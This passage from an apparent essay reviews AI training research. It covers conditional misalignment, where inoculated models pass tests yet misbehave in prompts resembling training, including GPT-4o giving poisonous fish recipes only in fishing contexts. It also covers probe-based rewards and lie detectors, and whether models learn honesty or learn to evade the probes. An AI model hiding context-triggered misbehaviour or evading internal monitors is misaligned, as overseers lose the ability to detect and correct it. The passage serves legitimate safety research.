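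Inoculation has limits too. When a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's work, it found no measurable benefit from the prompts in the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculation can hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a later prompt resembled the one from training, even if it said the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem without eliminating it. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably has both features, so its models may be less affected.

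In the same paper, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were harmless and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. A shard theorist would recognise this as an influence that is active only in some contexts. The example also complicates the advice to use contrast cases, because the harmless recipes were contrast cases of a sort, and they taught the model to limit its harmful answers to contexts related to fish.

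### Rewards read from inside the model

If approval is a poor guide to what a developer wants, the developer could try to base the reward on the model's internal activity instead. Language models form internal features that track abstract properties, such as whether a statement is likely to be true, and a small program called a probe estimates one of these features from the model's activity. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, for dealing with its own false claims.

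The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims in Gemma's long answers by searching the web. Then they trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from the activity inside a frozen copy of Gemma. During reinforcement learning, a probe flagged a doubtful claim, Gemma chose whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and other probes scored the outcome. Because the scoring probes read the frozen copy, Gemma could raise its reward only by writing text that made the copy respond differently, not by changing its own internal features.

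The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this, 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The remaining 10 points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. These 10 points are the best evidence of what the reward strengthened, because they reflect a change in how the model writes without a probe. Gemma still made about 63 claims per answer, almost as many as before, so the reduction was not simply the result of making fewer claims.

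The probes also worked about as well on the trained model's own activity as on the frozen copy's, which suggests that Gemma had not learned to disguise what it was doing. However, the researchers used Gemini's verdicts both to train the probes and to judge the results. They checked many of the verdicts by hand, but if Gemini makes regular mistakes about which claims are true, Gemma could have learned those mistakes and received credit for them, so Wentworth's objection applies to probes as much as to trainers.

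Other experiments show that success is not guaranteed. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with an internal lie detector can produce honest or evasive models, depending on how accurate the detector is, how widely the model explores and how close training keeps it to the original model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that after models were trained to satisfy probes that detect toxic language, newly trained probes could often detect it about as accurately as before. The models had not lost the concept of toxicity. They may still have learned to avoid toxic language, since a polite person also knows what an insult is, or they may have learned to avoid the old probes. Finding out which requires examining what the models write.

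How the probe is used in training also affects how easily a model learns to evade it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes adding the probe's score to the reward from letting the training method calculate exactly which internal changes would improve the score. The direct calculation gives training strong guidance on how to break the probe, whereas a model with the score in its reward has to find a way around the probe by chance before training can reinforce that behavior.

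These experiments resemble what Byrnes thinks happens in the human brain. In his theory, Sympathy Reward responds to a belief that a friend is happy, so an inborn circuit in effect reads a feature of a learned world model and produces reward from it. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he argues that the brain does not quickly learn to defeat this circuit because it stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. The reward changes what a person wants, but her beliefs about her friend depend on what she sees and hears, so she cannot come to believe "he is happy" more often just because the belief is pleasant. But in a language model, the same parameters hold both beliefs and desires, so a reward based on an internal feature can alter the feature.

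Byrnes thinks people are still vulnerable to this problem despite the separation, since they learn ways to avoid the discomfort of sympathy. He thinks a similar separation in AI is worth studying but may fail. Prasad's frozen copy is a crude version of this separation, because the rewards could not change the features that the scoring probes read.

### Text before reward, and no reward after release

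Language models differ from people in a way that affects what evidence from these models can show about human care. A child gets rewards from birth, while she is still forming her concepts. A language model reads an enormous amount of human writing before its first reward, so it already has concepts of kindness, flattery, cheating and graders, along with people's opinions of them.

This should help a developer who wants to attach reward to the user's good, because the model already has that concept. It also makes a model's good behaviour weak evidence of what reward can do. A model that comforts a grieving user may be drawing on millions of pages in which people comfort one another, with reward only making that behaviour more prominent. Bad behaviour is weak evidence too, because Yang and colleagues found much sycophancy before preference training, and Jose and Stastny traced the spread of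 misconduct to associations from pretraining. None of these models learned to care about anyone from reward alone. Human infants may not either, but they start with inborn circuits rather than a large body of text.

The other difference is that a model's training usually stops before people use it. Byrnes expects a human desire to fade once rewards no longer support it, but a released model does not go through this process. If it has learned to put a user's good ahead of her approval, angry replies will not undo that, though they may change its behaviour within a conversation. A model that has learned to flatter will also not improve by seeing the harm. Good behaviour after release therefore can't show that a model's values would survive the kind of continued learning that people go through.

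Companies keep retraining their models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new rewards. A model has less control over this process than a woman has when she chooses friends who will keep her kind, because it does not pick its prompts or graders. However, training can strengthen only answers that the model actually writes, so a model that never flatters anyone will not be rewarded for flattery. If an update goes wrong, the company can also bring back the earlier model, as OpenAI did within a week, whereas nobody can restore a friend who has been changed by the company of flatterers.
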